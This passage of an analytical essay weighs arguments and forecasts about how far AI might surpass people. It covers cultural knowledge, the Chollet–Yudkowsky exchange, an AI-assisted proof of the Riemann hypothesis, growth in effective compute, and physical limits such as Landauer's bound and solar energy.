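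Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method works best on every problem. They conclude that specialised systems will outperform general ones, and that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry. Their conclusion goes further than the theorem, which covers all possible problems, including vast numbers with no pattern to learn. Real problems often share structure, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several related tasks can improve performance on each.

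The positive correlations between benchmarks also count against a strong trade-off between abilities, since models that are better at mathematics tend to be better at programming too. Krakauer found that most correlations turned negative after he removed the general factor, with an average of −0.24. This is poor evidence that models gain one ability by giving up another, because removing a factor that weights five tests almost equally forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25.

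Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a replacement for AGI. A system has this intelligence if it can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do and to perform useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. The proposal resembles Chollet's definition, but they object to calling such a system general and to measuring progress against people.

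Learning speed can be measured in units of time, but comparing it across domains still requires weights. If one system learns chess in an hour and plumbing in ten days, and another learns each in two days, which learns faster overall depends on how much chess and plumbing count. Requiring AI to exceed people at every human task avoids the need for weights, but like other forms of dominance, it establishes which is better without measuring by how much. For tasks beyond human ability, Goldfeder and colleagues require "utility", which they leave others to define.

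## The argument from accumulated knowledge and growing computation

Most forecasts that AI will leave people far behind do not start from a scale of intelligence. They start from an argument about knowledge and computation:

1. Much of what people achieve depends on knowledge built up over many generations.
2. One machine can hold and use far more of that knowledge than one person can.
3. Knowledge of hardware and algorithms keeps making computation more productive.
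4. Added computation produces added capability.
5. So machines will come to exceed unaided people by a very large margin.

The first two premises support only a modest version of the conclusion. An unaided person works from memory, so a machine that knew much of what is in the world's libraries would beat any individual at many tasks, even if it reasoned no better than they did. The argument needs the third and fourth premises to show that the lead will keep growing.

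### Knowledge that no individual could rediscover

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who study how culture evolves, defended something close to the first premise in a 2011 paper, *The Cultural Niche*. They argued that people spread across the planet because they learn from one another, not because individuals are clever enough to work out how to live in each new place. In 1846 ice trapped the ships of the British explorer Sir John Franklin near King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic. The whole crew eventually died, in a region where Inuit families had long lived. The sailors were presumably no less intelligent than the Inuit, but they had not grown up learning how to hunt seals there or build snow houses.

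A population can also lose knowledge while its brains stay the same. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many older members of an isolated Inuit group in north-west Greenland, and the survivors did not know how to make kayaks or bows. They went without both for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them.

Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, call an individual's cognitive capacity "intelligence" and the wider ability to solve problems, including with tools, "techne". Human intelligence has not changed much, so the progress from kayaks to container ships is progress in techne.

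The first premise is therefore well supported, but it could weaken the argument for superhuman machines. If culture explains most of what people achieve, then brains explain less, and a better brain might not add much.

### Chollet's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet drew roughly that conclusion in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that a mind is one part of a system that includes a body, an upbringing and a society's tools, so improving the mind alone achieves little. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned a single language of a few thousand words and never seen writing. People with exceptional IQs today do not take over the world or solve most of its major problems. Chollet expected civilisation as a whole to produce superhuman AI eventually, but he thought such an AI could not design its own successor alone, just as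 no person could.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He thought exceptional people were poor evidence about what a different kind of mind could do, because human brains all share one design. Similarly, the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket doesn't show that people can't build one. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, and half the population carried each of them, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. That is too rare for evolution to favour the combination, so complex abilities have to be nearly universal in a species, and the cleverest person is a slightly better version of everyone else.

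Chollet also argued, as LeCun later did, that human intelligence is specialised rather than general. Yudkowsky replied that some specialisms are much broader than others, and illustrated this with ways of predicting a coin. One rule always gives heads a 73% chance. A second starts with no opinion and, after M heads and N tails, gives heads a chance of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about two thirds. The second rule does almost as well as the first on the coin that suits the first, and far better on most other coins. A person would also notice if heads and tails alternated, a pattern the second rule never detects.

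Yudkowsky's best example was Go. Human masters rely on teachers and a huge stock of recorded games. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did not need this accumulated knowledge. It started with no human games, played against itself, and was far above the human level after three days.

Go is an unusually favourable case, though. Its rules are exact and every game ends with a clear result, so a program can practise without limit by itself, which isn't possible in medicine or diplomacy. Yudkowsky asked what the relevant difference is between Go and other kinds of thinking, and access to quick, reliable feedback seems to be a large part of the answer.

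The two also disagreed about whether brains limit the pace of AI research. Chollet held that they had never been a significant limit. Yudkowsky imagined running AI researchers' brains 1,000 times as fast while their computers stayed the same. He guessed that research might speed up only 50 times because the researchers would have to wait for experiments, but Chollet's view would require almost no speedup. He added that large groups of people combine their thinking badly. For example, in 1999 Garry Kasparov beat thousands of chess players who had agreed on their moves in an online forum.

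Chollet argued that scientific progress has been steady rather than accelerating, despite ever more researchers and better tools. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent decades but blamed human institutions, and he noted that the world economy has grown exponentially. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding thinks that asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can. Economic growth has sped up sharply before, but Vinding is somewhat sceptical of an explosion because of recent trends in economic and hardware growth.

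Chollet is right that a superb brain with no education would achieve little, but pretraining gives language models a large share of the written culture that he considered essential. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disliked Chollet's essay but found some valuable criticism in it. The part that has lasted best is perhaps Chollet's warning that a single AI system may outdo any person and still achieve less than the civilisation that produced it. This warning does not contradict the fifth step of the argument, which compares machines only with unaided people.

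### Whether models recombine knowledge or extend it

A person who read 300 words a minute for four hours every day would read about 1.6 billion words in 60 years. Meta's Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, several thousand times as much. Neither the reader nor the model remembers everything, and writing leaves out skills that people mostly learn by watching, such as building a kayak. But the second premise is hard to dispute for written subjects.

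It is less clear that holding so much knowledge lets a machine add to it. The best test so far is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes a March interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao said that such a problem would almost certainly need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. A machine that has read widely should have an advantage at finding such connections.

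On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how they confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis and ran several independent proof checkers. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

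The proof seems to depend on breadth. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had the widest spread, equivalent to an even division among 12 fields, and the highest share of links between steps in different fields, at 29%. These figures are rough, because Zador is not a mathematician and did the sorting automatically, largely from file names. The proof's length alone may also have spread it across more fields. So far mathematicians have seen no new kind of mathematics in it, but Williams cautions that its length and rough state make its ideas hard to judge. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

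Even if models only recombine what people already know, as critics sometimes say, this restricts them little in mathematics, where every theorem follows from the axioms and the difficulty is in finding the proof. If recombination was enough to settle the field's most famous open problem, it can go well beyond what people have managed. The limit is clearer in fields such as medicine, where no combination of existing papers can show whether a new drug is safe if the answer depends on a fact about the body that nobody has measured.

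#### What the human contributed

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge describes his part. He was trying to combine two very different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a real setting that resembled it. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and made tens of suggestions that amazed him. One concerned a chain of operations called theta lifts, which had to replace a trick that is hard to carry out with whole numbers. For a sum of length X, Claude proposed a chain of length √X, which Alpöge expected would astonish other mathematicians.

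Alpöge, a leading mathematician, chose the direction, and Claude did much of the work that followed. Together they did what no mathematician had done without AI. Nobody has reported a run in which Claude started without Alpöge's idea, so the result doesn't show what Claude would have done alone. The timeline in Alpöge's letter covers less than six weeks, from an OpenAI announcement on 6 October to a more general version of the theorem on 16 November.

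Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI assistance, has also attempted a different proof in a draft of more than 900 pages. Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready and has a number of problems. If he can repair it, the hypothesis was within reach of a person without AI at about the same time, and AI's lead on this problem was months or perhaps a few years. Otherwise, the size of the lead remains unknown.

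Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything that can be definitely tested, including making AI better at making AI. Williams suggests that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The two views are compatible, because a wedding plan can't be definitely tested. The proof is strong evidence for the second premise in fields where computers can check the answers, but fairly weak evidence elsewhere.

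### Tenfold a year

The third premise is the easiest to quantify. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three factors.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Factor over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| More calculation per dollar of hardware | 1.5 | About 58 |
| More spending on hardware | 2.5 | About 9,500 |
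| Less calculation needed for the same result | 3 | About 59,000 |

Multiplying the yearly factors gives 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. After ten years of tenfold annual growth, a company could run ten billion copies of a model for every copy it can run today, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

The third row measures how much calculation it takes to train a model to a fixed standard, such as the score of AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. The calculation needed to match that score has fallen by a factor of about three each year, mostly through many small improvements. For modern models, Ho and colleagues estimate a factor of about six, which would raise the total from 11.25 to 22.5 a year.

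Small disagreements about yearly growth become enormous over a decade. If effective compute grew 22.5-fold a year, it would grow about 33 trillion-fold in ten years, compared with about ten million-fold if it grew fivefold a year. "Ten billion" is therefore best read as one value in a very wide range.

The second row does not belong to the premise, because it comes from money rather than knowledge. It is also the least likely to last. If companies spent $100 billion in the first year and multiplied that by 2.5 every year, they would be spending about $950 trillion after ten years, several times the output of the world economy. Physical limits may eventually slow the other two factors, but growth in spending will have to slow sooner.

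Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of a fixed piece of AI work to fall at least fourfold a year, even without any growth in spending. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in computation today would cost about $240,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Work that only the richest companies can now afford could become ordinary even if models stopped getting smarter. The saving would be smaller if useful work increasingly required larger models, or if attackers and defenders in computer security kept outspending each other.

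The growth rates are also not guaranteed to continue. Researchers have sustained them partly by putting in more and more effort. Genewein and colleagues describe a race between the help AI gives research and the rising difficulty of further progress. A small difference between these two rates would decide the outcome over a decade, but nobody can yet measure that difference well.

### From computation to capability

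Ten billion times as much effective compute need not mean ten billion times as much capability. Genewein and colleagues contrast logarithmic growth, in which capability rises by a fixed amount each time compute grows tenfold, with growth in proportion to compute. Intermediate cases are also possible, such as capability doubling with every tenfold increase in compute. The table shows all three for an imaginary system that starts with a capability of 100.

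| Years | Effective compute | Capability gains 10 points per tenfold increase | Capability doubles per tenfold increase | Capability grows in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 130 | 800 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 200 | 102,400 | 1 trillion |

People who expect a vast gap tend to have something like the last column in mind, and sceptics something like the first. But capability has no agreed unit, so the same progress can belong in either column. METR's time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, roughly as fast as estimated effective compute. Epoch AI's index for many of the same models has gained something like 13 points a year. Capability is therefore growing in proportion to compute by the first measure, but with the logarithm of compute by the second. The rates come from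 different periods, so the match is rough, but the measures would still conflict if the figures changed somewhat.

Forecasters who agree on a measure can still disagree about how it will grow with computation. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, report strong disagreement over how far time horizons should grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and say that different answers can lead to vastly different predictions. Partly for this reason, they now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

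Logarithmic growth can still produce a large gap. Suppose a chess program gains 200 Elo points from every tenfold increase in compute. After ten such increases it is 2,000 points stronger, and by the Elo formula it should outscore its earlier self by 100,000 to 1. In a task with no opponent, the same improvement might hardly matter. The fourth premise is therefore true only in the weak sense that more compute has generally brought more capability. How much more depends on the task and on what people choose to measure.

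Growth could also accelerate if AI improves AI research, with each doubling of capability taking less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, the second six, the third three, and so on. The total never exceeds 24 months, so in theory capability becomes infinite within two years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Real capability can't become infinite, and Genewein and colleagues expect the curve to bend into an S shape long before then, though nobody knows where it would start to bend.

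The philosopher David Thorstad doubts there is good evidence for such an explosion. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his criticism, many of the examples in Bostrom's book are only plausible descriptions of AI improving rapidly, and others restate the hypothesis they are meant to support. The criticism predates METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. That estimate is evidence of self-reinforcing growth, but one doubling in speed does not show that another will follow.

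### What extra computation buys a digital mind

People benefit from faster computers too, but they can't install them in their heads. Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital systems that increase with more or better hardware:

- They can take in and produce information faster.
- They can think faster, or follow more lines of thought at once.
- They can have much larger working memories and memorise far more.
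- They can move to a newer or more efficient computer.
- Their owners can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned.
- Copies can share their experience directly, for example by averaging the changes that learning makes to their weights.

A medical school takes years to train each doctor, whereas a company that has trained one model can copy it thousands of times in an afternoon. If one copy learned to recognise a new disease, developers could in principle pass the ability on to all the others, but doctors would have to read about it or go on a course.

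These advantages lead most directly to two of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, speed superintelligence and collective superintelligence. He imagined an emulated human brain that ran 10,000 times as fast as a biological one and so could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence is best at problems that divide into parts.

Both forms have weaknesses. A fast mind still has to wait for cells to grow or a court to sit. A million identical copies would finish an enormous amount of work, but they would tend to make the same mistakes. On *Humanity's First Exam*, extra tries at each question barely raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score.

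Additional speed and copies contribute less to Bostrom's third form, quality superintelligence. A chimpanzee given a thousand years, or a thousand companions, would probably not discover calculus. Extra compute can improve quality if developers use it to train better models, but nothing in the list above guarantees that it will. Bostrom thought any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, so even a mind that is only faster might develop quality superintelligence through research, though this depends on the same uncertain returns to research as the rest of the argument.

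Slow communication may have helped people think abstractly. Genewein and colleagues discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people have to form compact, abstract ideas because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine without this limit might not need such ideas and so might not develop them. The Riemann proof, at 17 million lines, fits this worry fairly well, though models trained on human writing can clearly also use human abstractions.

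### Forecasts of when and forecasts of how far

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, published the most famous version of the whole argument in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He forecast that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. To get this figure, he put one brain at 10^16 calculations per second and humanity, rounded up to ten billion people, at 10^26. He then estimated that a year's spending on computers in the mid-2040s would buy 10^35, a billion times humanity's total. Kurzweil therefore assumed the strongest form of the fourth premise, in which intelligence grows in proportion to calculation.

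The AI Futures Project is more careful about what it compares, and its forecasts concern dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with such a system would rather lay off all its human programmers than give up AI for programming. The date moved partly because Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought the system would need from three years to one. The forecast therefore depended on his judgement about the threshold as well as on the speed of progress.

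In November the project changed its forecast dates again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's report that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even with its most aggressive settings, their model had estimated a less than 4% chance of this by November. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI.

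| Forecast | What it predicts | Date | Size of the lead over people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Machine intelligence far beyond humanity's | 2045 | A billionfold, in calculations per second |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | Companies would rather lose their programmers than their AI | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | No figure |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Automated researchers worth more than the best human team | 2027 | No figure |
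| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No figure |

Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of which gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement provides less support than agreement between independent estimates would. METR's estimate concerns one company, and some of the other inputs are that company's own reports of how much AI helps its staff. The forecasters published in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion.

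Recent forecasts about mathematics were badly wrong in the other direction, predicting progress too late. In October Tao suggested that people and AI together might make further progress on the Riemann hypothesis around 2050. Mowshowitz reports that the forecasting site Metaculus predicted the 2040s as late as July, and still predicted 2035 shortly before the announcement. These errors are a good reason to take early dates seriously, but they are little evidence of how far AI will go, since a forecaster can misjudge when a proof will arrive without having any view on what comes after it.

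A forecaster who expects AI to pass people sooner may also expect it to exceed them by less. Suppose one forecaster expects AI to overtake the best researchers in 2027 and then level off at twice their speed. Another expects AI to overtake them only in 2045 but eventually to do a century of their work in a year. The second forecaster expects AI to pass researchers 18 years later but eventually to work fifty times as fast as the first forecaster expects.

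The two forecasts also need different evidence. Forecasters can estimate when AI will match the best researchers by extending a trend to a level that people have already reached. To estimate how far AI will go afterwards, they need to know how far the best human work can be surpassed. Faster progress would bring AI to the limit of what is possible sooner without raising that limit.

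## How much room there is above the human level

Capability has no agreed unit, so the most detailed estimates of how far AI could exceed people use computation instead. They compare the computation a brain does while a person learns with the most that software, chips and energy supplies could ever provide.

### A lifetime of learning

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how fast a computer would have to be to do any cognitive task as well as the brain, given the right software. One method counts signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each passes on perhaps 0.1 to 1 signals a second. If reproducing the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP), the computer needs between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. After consulting more than 30 experts,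 Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough.

A person who learns for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, therefore uses roughly 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, so a single H100 would also need about 32 years to do that much computation.

The range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second gives a lifetime total of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, but the true figure could lie outside it. Carlsmith put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP per second at under 10%, which leaves some chance of a lifetime total above 10^30. He warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. He was estimating how much calculation would be enough, and a cleverer design might need far less. A real computer would also need enough memory and fast enough connections.

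### Where the orders of magnitude come from

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) used the figure of 10^24 to estimate how much further effective compute could grow in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a note for the research group Forethought. Their estimates are in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and ignore human obstacles such as regulation. The note gives about 13 orders of magnitude for software, but the table uses the figure of 12 from their companion paper, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

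| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software that learns as efficiently as people | 5 | The brain estimate and a guess about a future training run |
| Software that learns more efficiently than people | 7 | Mostly expert guesses |
| More efficient chips | 6 | A physical limit and an idealised circuit |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | 5 | Sunlight, and AI's possible share of energy |
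| More chips, using the Sun's whole output | 9 | The Sun's output |

The rows add up to 32 orders, or 23 without the last one.

The five orders of magnitude in the first row come from assuming that the first AI to match top human experts will take 10^29 FLOP to train. A person learns with 10^24, so software that learned as efficiently would need 100,000 times less training compute. Davidson and colleagues got 10^29 by assuming that the ratio of training compute between OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-4 would be the same as between GPT-4 and GPT-2. They also treated one computer operation as equal in value to one brain operation, though they acknowledge that either could be worth more.

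The next seven orders of magnitude come from several ways in which learning could be more efficient than it is in people. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and much of what they study is badly taught. They can share what they know only through language, and evolution found the brain's learning methods by blind search. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a range for each possible gain. Better data might multiply efficiency by 3 to 300, for example, and fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm by 3 to 30. Multiplying the low ends gives four orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lowered the high end to ten because a larger figure seemed extreme and some gains might overlap, so the midpoint is seven.

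One reader asked why better data could not multiply efficiency by three million. Another added up the high ends of the ranges and got 14 orders of magnitude where the paper gave 12. Davidson accepted the correction and explained that he had interviewed people about possible gains and asked them to guess the sizes. He called the range for fundamental improvements "especially ungrounded". The summary now gives 6 to 16 orders for all software gains after AI takes over AI research. These guesses are some evidence, but they give little reason to reject an estimate of 2 or 20.

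### Landauer's limit

The chip estimate has a much firmer starting point. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least

kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. One joule therefore pays for at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures.

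Ordinary chips erase bits all the time. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. When it outputs 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and the output doesn't show which. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), processors can lose as much as one bit per gate in this way.

An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and produces 8, so it erases about 8. Davidson and colleagues allowed a little extra for intermediate steps and rounded up to 10. Dividing 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule by 10 gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. They estimate that current chips manage about 10^13, so the limit is three million times higher, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

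A chip built to this limit would be useless, because random heat motion would keep flipping its bits. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times the minimum energy. That alone would reduce the room for improvement from 6.5 orders of magnitude to between 4.5 and 5.5. The assumption of ten erasures per operation is also optimistic. Ho and colleagues expect even a very efficient chip to switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation, which is simpler than an 8-bit one. The chip also has to charge the wires between the transistors.

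The central estimate, which allows for all this, is that chips of the present kind could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, with a one-standard-deviation range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times. Efficiency has recently doubled every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 200-fold improvement would take about two decades. The other four orders of magnitude in the Forethought estimate would need a different technology.

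Reversible computing is one possible way around Landauer's limit, which applies only to erasing bits. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run its steps backwards, so it can avoid erasing them. But it would require a substantial redesign of today's chips, and nobody knows how far it could go in practice. Six orders of magnitude is therefore an optimistic figure for chips that erase bits, but it is not an upper limit for chips that avoid doing so.

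Landauer's limit also helps check the brain estimate. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second at body temperature. At ten erasures per operation, that allows 7 × 10^20 FLOP per second, close to the 10^21 that Carlsmith thought a computer was unlikely to need. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, it gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, about five times as many as the chips in the Forethought note.

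### Energy from the Earth and the Sun

AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity when Davidson and colleagues wrote. They suppose that this share could grow a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply 3,000-fold. Together, these changes would increase the energy available to AI chips 300,000-fold, or a little over five orders of magnitude.

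The world uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, so 3,000 times as much would be 6 × 10^16 watts, about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. This is physically possible, but it would leave much less light for forests and crops. The Sun radiates about 4 × 10^26 watts in total, several billion times the 6 × 10^16 watts above. Collecting nearly all of it, with machines orbiting the Sun, would provide the last nine orders of magnitude.

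Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* objects to a much smaller plan, for computing clusters that use 100 gigawatts. It points out that a country can't make more of one advanced product without making more of everything that goes into it, and that people have to approve plans and move materials at every stage. Davidson and colleagues would reply that robots could eventually mine the materials and build the factories, including factories for more robots. They also expect chip production to be the slowest part of AI development to automate. The objection is a good reason not to read 23 orders of magnitude as a forecast for the next few decades, but it does not lower the physical limit.

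### The training run that has not happened

GPT-6 now exists, and its training used far less computation than the Forethought note assumed. Our World in Data reported on 2 December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate of training computation in Epoch AI's database, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the note's 10^29. The database has no figure for about half of its notable models, including many of the newest, so it may be missing a larger training run.

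Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took even less compute to train, under 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that this total includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that the largest Claude models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

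The guess of 10^29 relied on each numbered GPT model using about 100 times as much computation as its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that this pattern had broken by GPT-5. A run of 10^29 FLOP is still some way off. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected Microsoft's Wisconsin site to manage over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so at that rate a run of 10^29 would occupy the whole site for nearly two years.

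How GPT-6 Astra compares with a person depends heavily on the brain estimate:

| Brain's FLOP per second | Lifetime of learning | GPT-6 Astra's training, in lifetimes | A run of 10^29 FLOP, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 94,000 | 10 million |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 940 | 100,000 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 9 | 1,000 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

On the central estimate, software would have to become about 1,000 times as efficient, rather than 100,000 times, for a model like GPT-6 Astra to learn with as little computation as a person. This lowers the first row of the Forethought estimate from five orders of magnitude to three, and the total from 23 to 21. It assumes that GPT-6 Astra is roughly at the human level, which overrates it in some fields and greatly underrates it in others. If AI that matches top experts at everything needs a larger training run, the required efficiency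 gain will be between 1,000 and 100,000 times.

A total of 21 is also more consistent with the rest of the estimate. Davidson and colleagues measured hardware growth from the chips of early 2025, but a run of 10^29 FLOP would need far more hardware than companies had then. The record run of mid-2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Growing from there to 10^29 would use up about two of the 11 orders of magnitude of hardware growth, which the published total counts twice.

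### Whether calculation can buy ability

Davidson and colleagues use past models to estimate how much capability the room in compute could bring. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has brought an improvement about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If this continues, 23 orders of magnitude more effective compute would bring between seven and eight such improvements, and 32 orders would bring between ten and eleven.

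Progress since GPT-4 suggests the jumps could add a lot of capability. GPT-6 Astra came out three and a half years later and used about 47 times as much training compute. If algorithms also became three to six times as efficient each year, effective compute grew by a factor of 2,200 to 25,000, or one to one and a half jumps. Over the same period, METR's time horizon for OpenAI's models rose from four minutes to about a working week. Either a jump near the human level matters more than the earlier ones did, or the estimates of algorithmic progress leave out much of what reinforcement learning added.

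But further gains in ability may require far more computation. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* argues that developers cannot make up for inefficient learning by adding more data and compute. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as companies already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. If methods stay the same, this is a serious problem for forecasts about the next few years, but less so for an estimate of ultimate limits, which allows for 300,000 times as much energy and far more efficient software.

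Data is a harder problem because much of the progress in language models came from using text that people had already written, and more computation does not produce more of that text. Davidson agreed with a reader who raised this, and called the neglect of data one of the biggest weaknesses of his model and of most thinking about an intelligence explosion. He expects AI systems to produce their own training material, which may teach particular skills better than internet text does. That should be easiest where computers can check the answers.

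### Whether the gains multiply

Adding orders of magnitude means multiplying the gains. This is valid for the two hardware gains, efficiency and power, because operations per joule multiplied by joules per second gives operations per second. If chips become ten times as efficient and get ten times as much power, they do a hundred times as many operations per second.

It is less certain that software gains multiply with hardware gains. A better training method often works on any number of chips, and Davidson and colleagues think new chips may make further software improvements possible. But one reader of Davidson and Houlden warned that an insight that helps at one scale may stop helping when the system is ten or a hundred times larger. The same reader objected to treating "software" as a single number. A method that cuts the compute needed to train a model a thousandfold may not cut the compute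 needed to run it, in which case the owner can't run a thousand times as many copies.

The best algorithm and the most efficient chip may also be incompatible. Ho and colleagues point out that chip designers save energy by specialising, but a specialised chip can do fewer kinds of calculation. Counting operations also leaves out memory and communication. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Counting operations alone would have underestimated the growth in this case, but it could overestimate growth when memory is short.

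Distance slows communication within the largest computers. Light travels only 16 centimetres during one tick of an H100's clock and takes more than 16 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit. A computer that used all the Sun's energy would therefore have parts that could exchange only a few messages an hour. It could run an enormous number of separate minds, but not a single mind that thinks quickly. The last nine orders of magnitude therefore matter more for how many AIs could run than for how capable one of them could be.

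### Whether the brain is far from the best possible

Human brains must be small enough to pass through the birth canal and must run on the energy in food. Their signals travel at about 100 metres a second at most, millions of times slower than light. People with broadly the same brain design also differ widely in how quickly they learn, which would be surprising if the design were close to perfect.

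On the other hand, evolution has been improving brains for hundreds of millions of years, mostly while energy was scarce, and the lifetime total of 10^24 FLOP leaves this out. A child starts with a brain already shaped for learning, while developers usually start a language model with random weights. If some of evolution's work belongs in the comparison, people learn less efficiently than the total suggests, and AI may already be closer to human efficiency.

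Historical examples conflict on how large the remaining gain could be. One reader of Davidson and Houlden noted that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors had more room to improve because they started out much worse than anything evolution had produced. For AI training, he knew of no confirmed efficiency gain much above two orders of magnitude at a fixed level of ability. But such figures only measure how efficiently developers can repeat an old result. The gain could be larger for results that the old methods could not reach, and he had no data on those.

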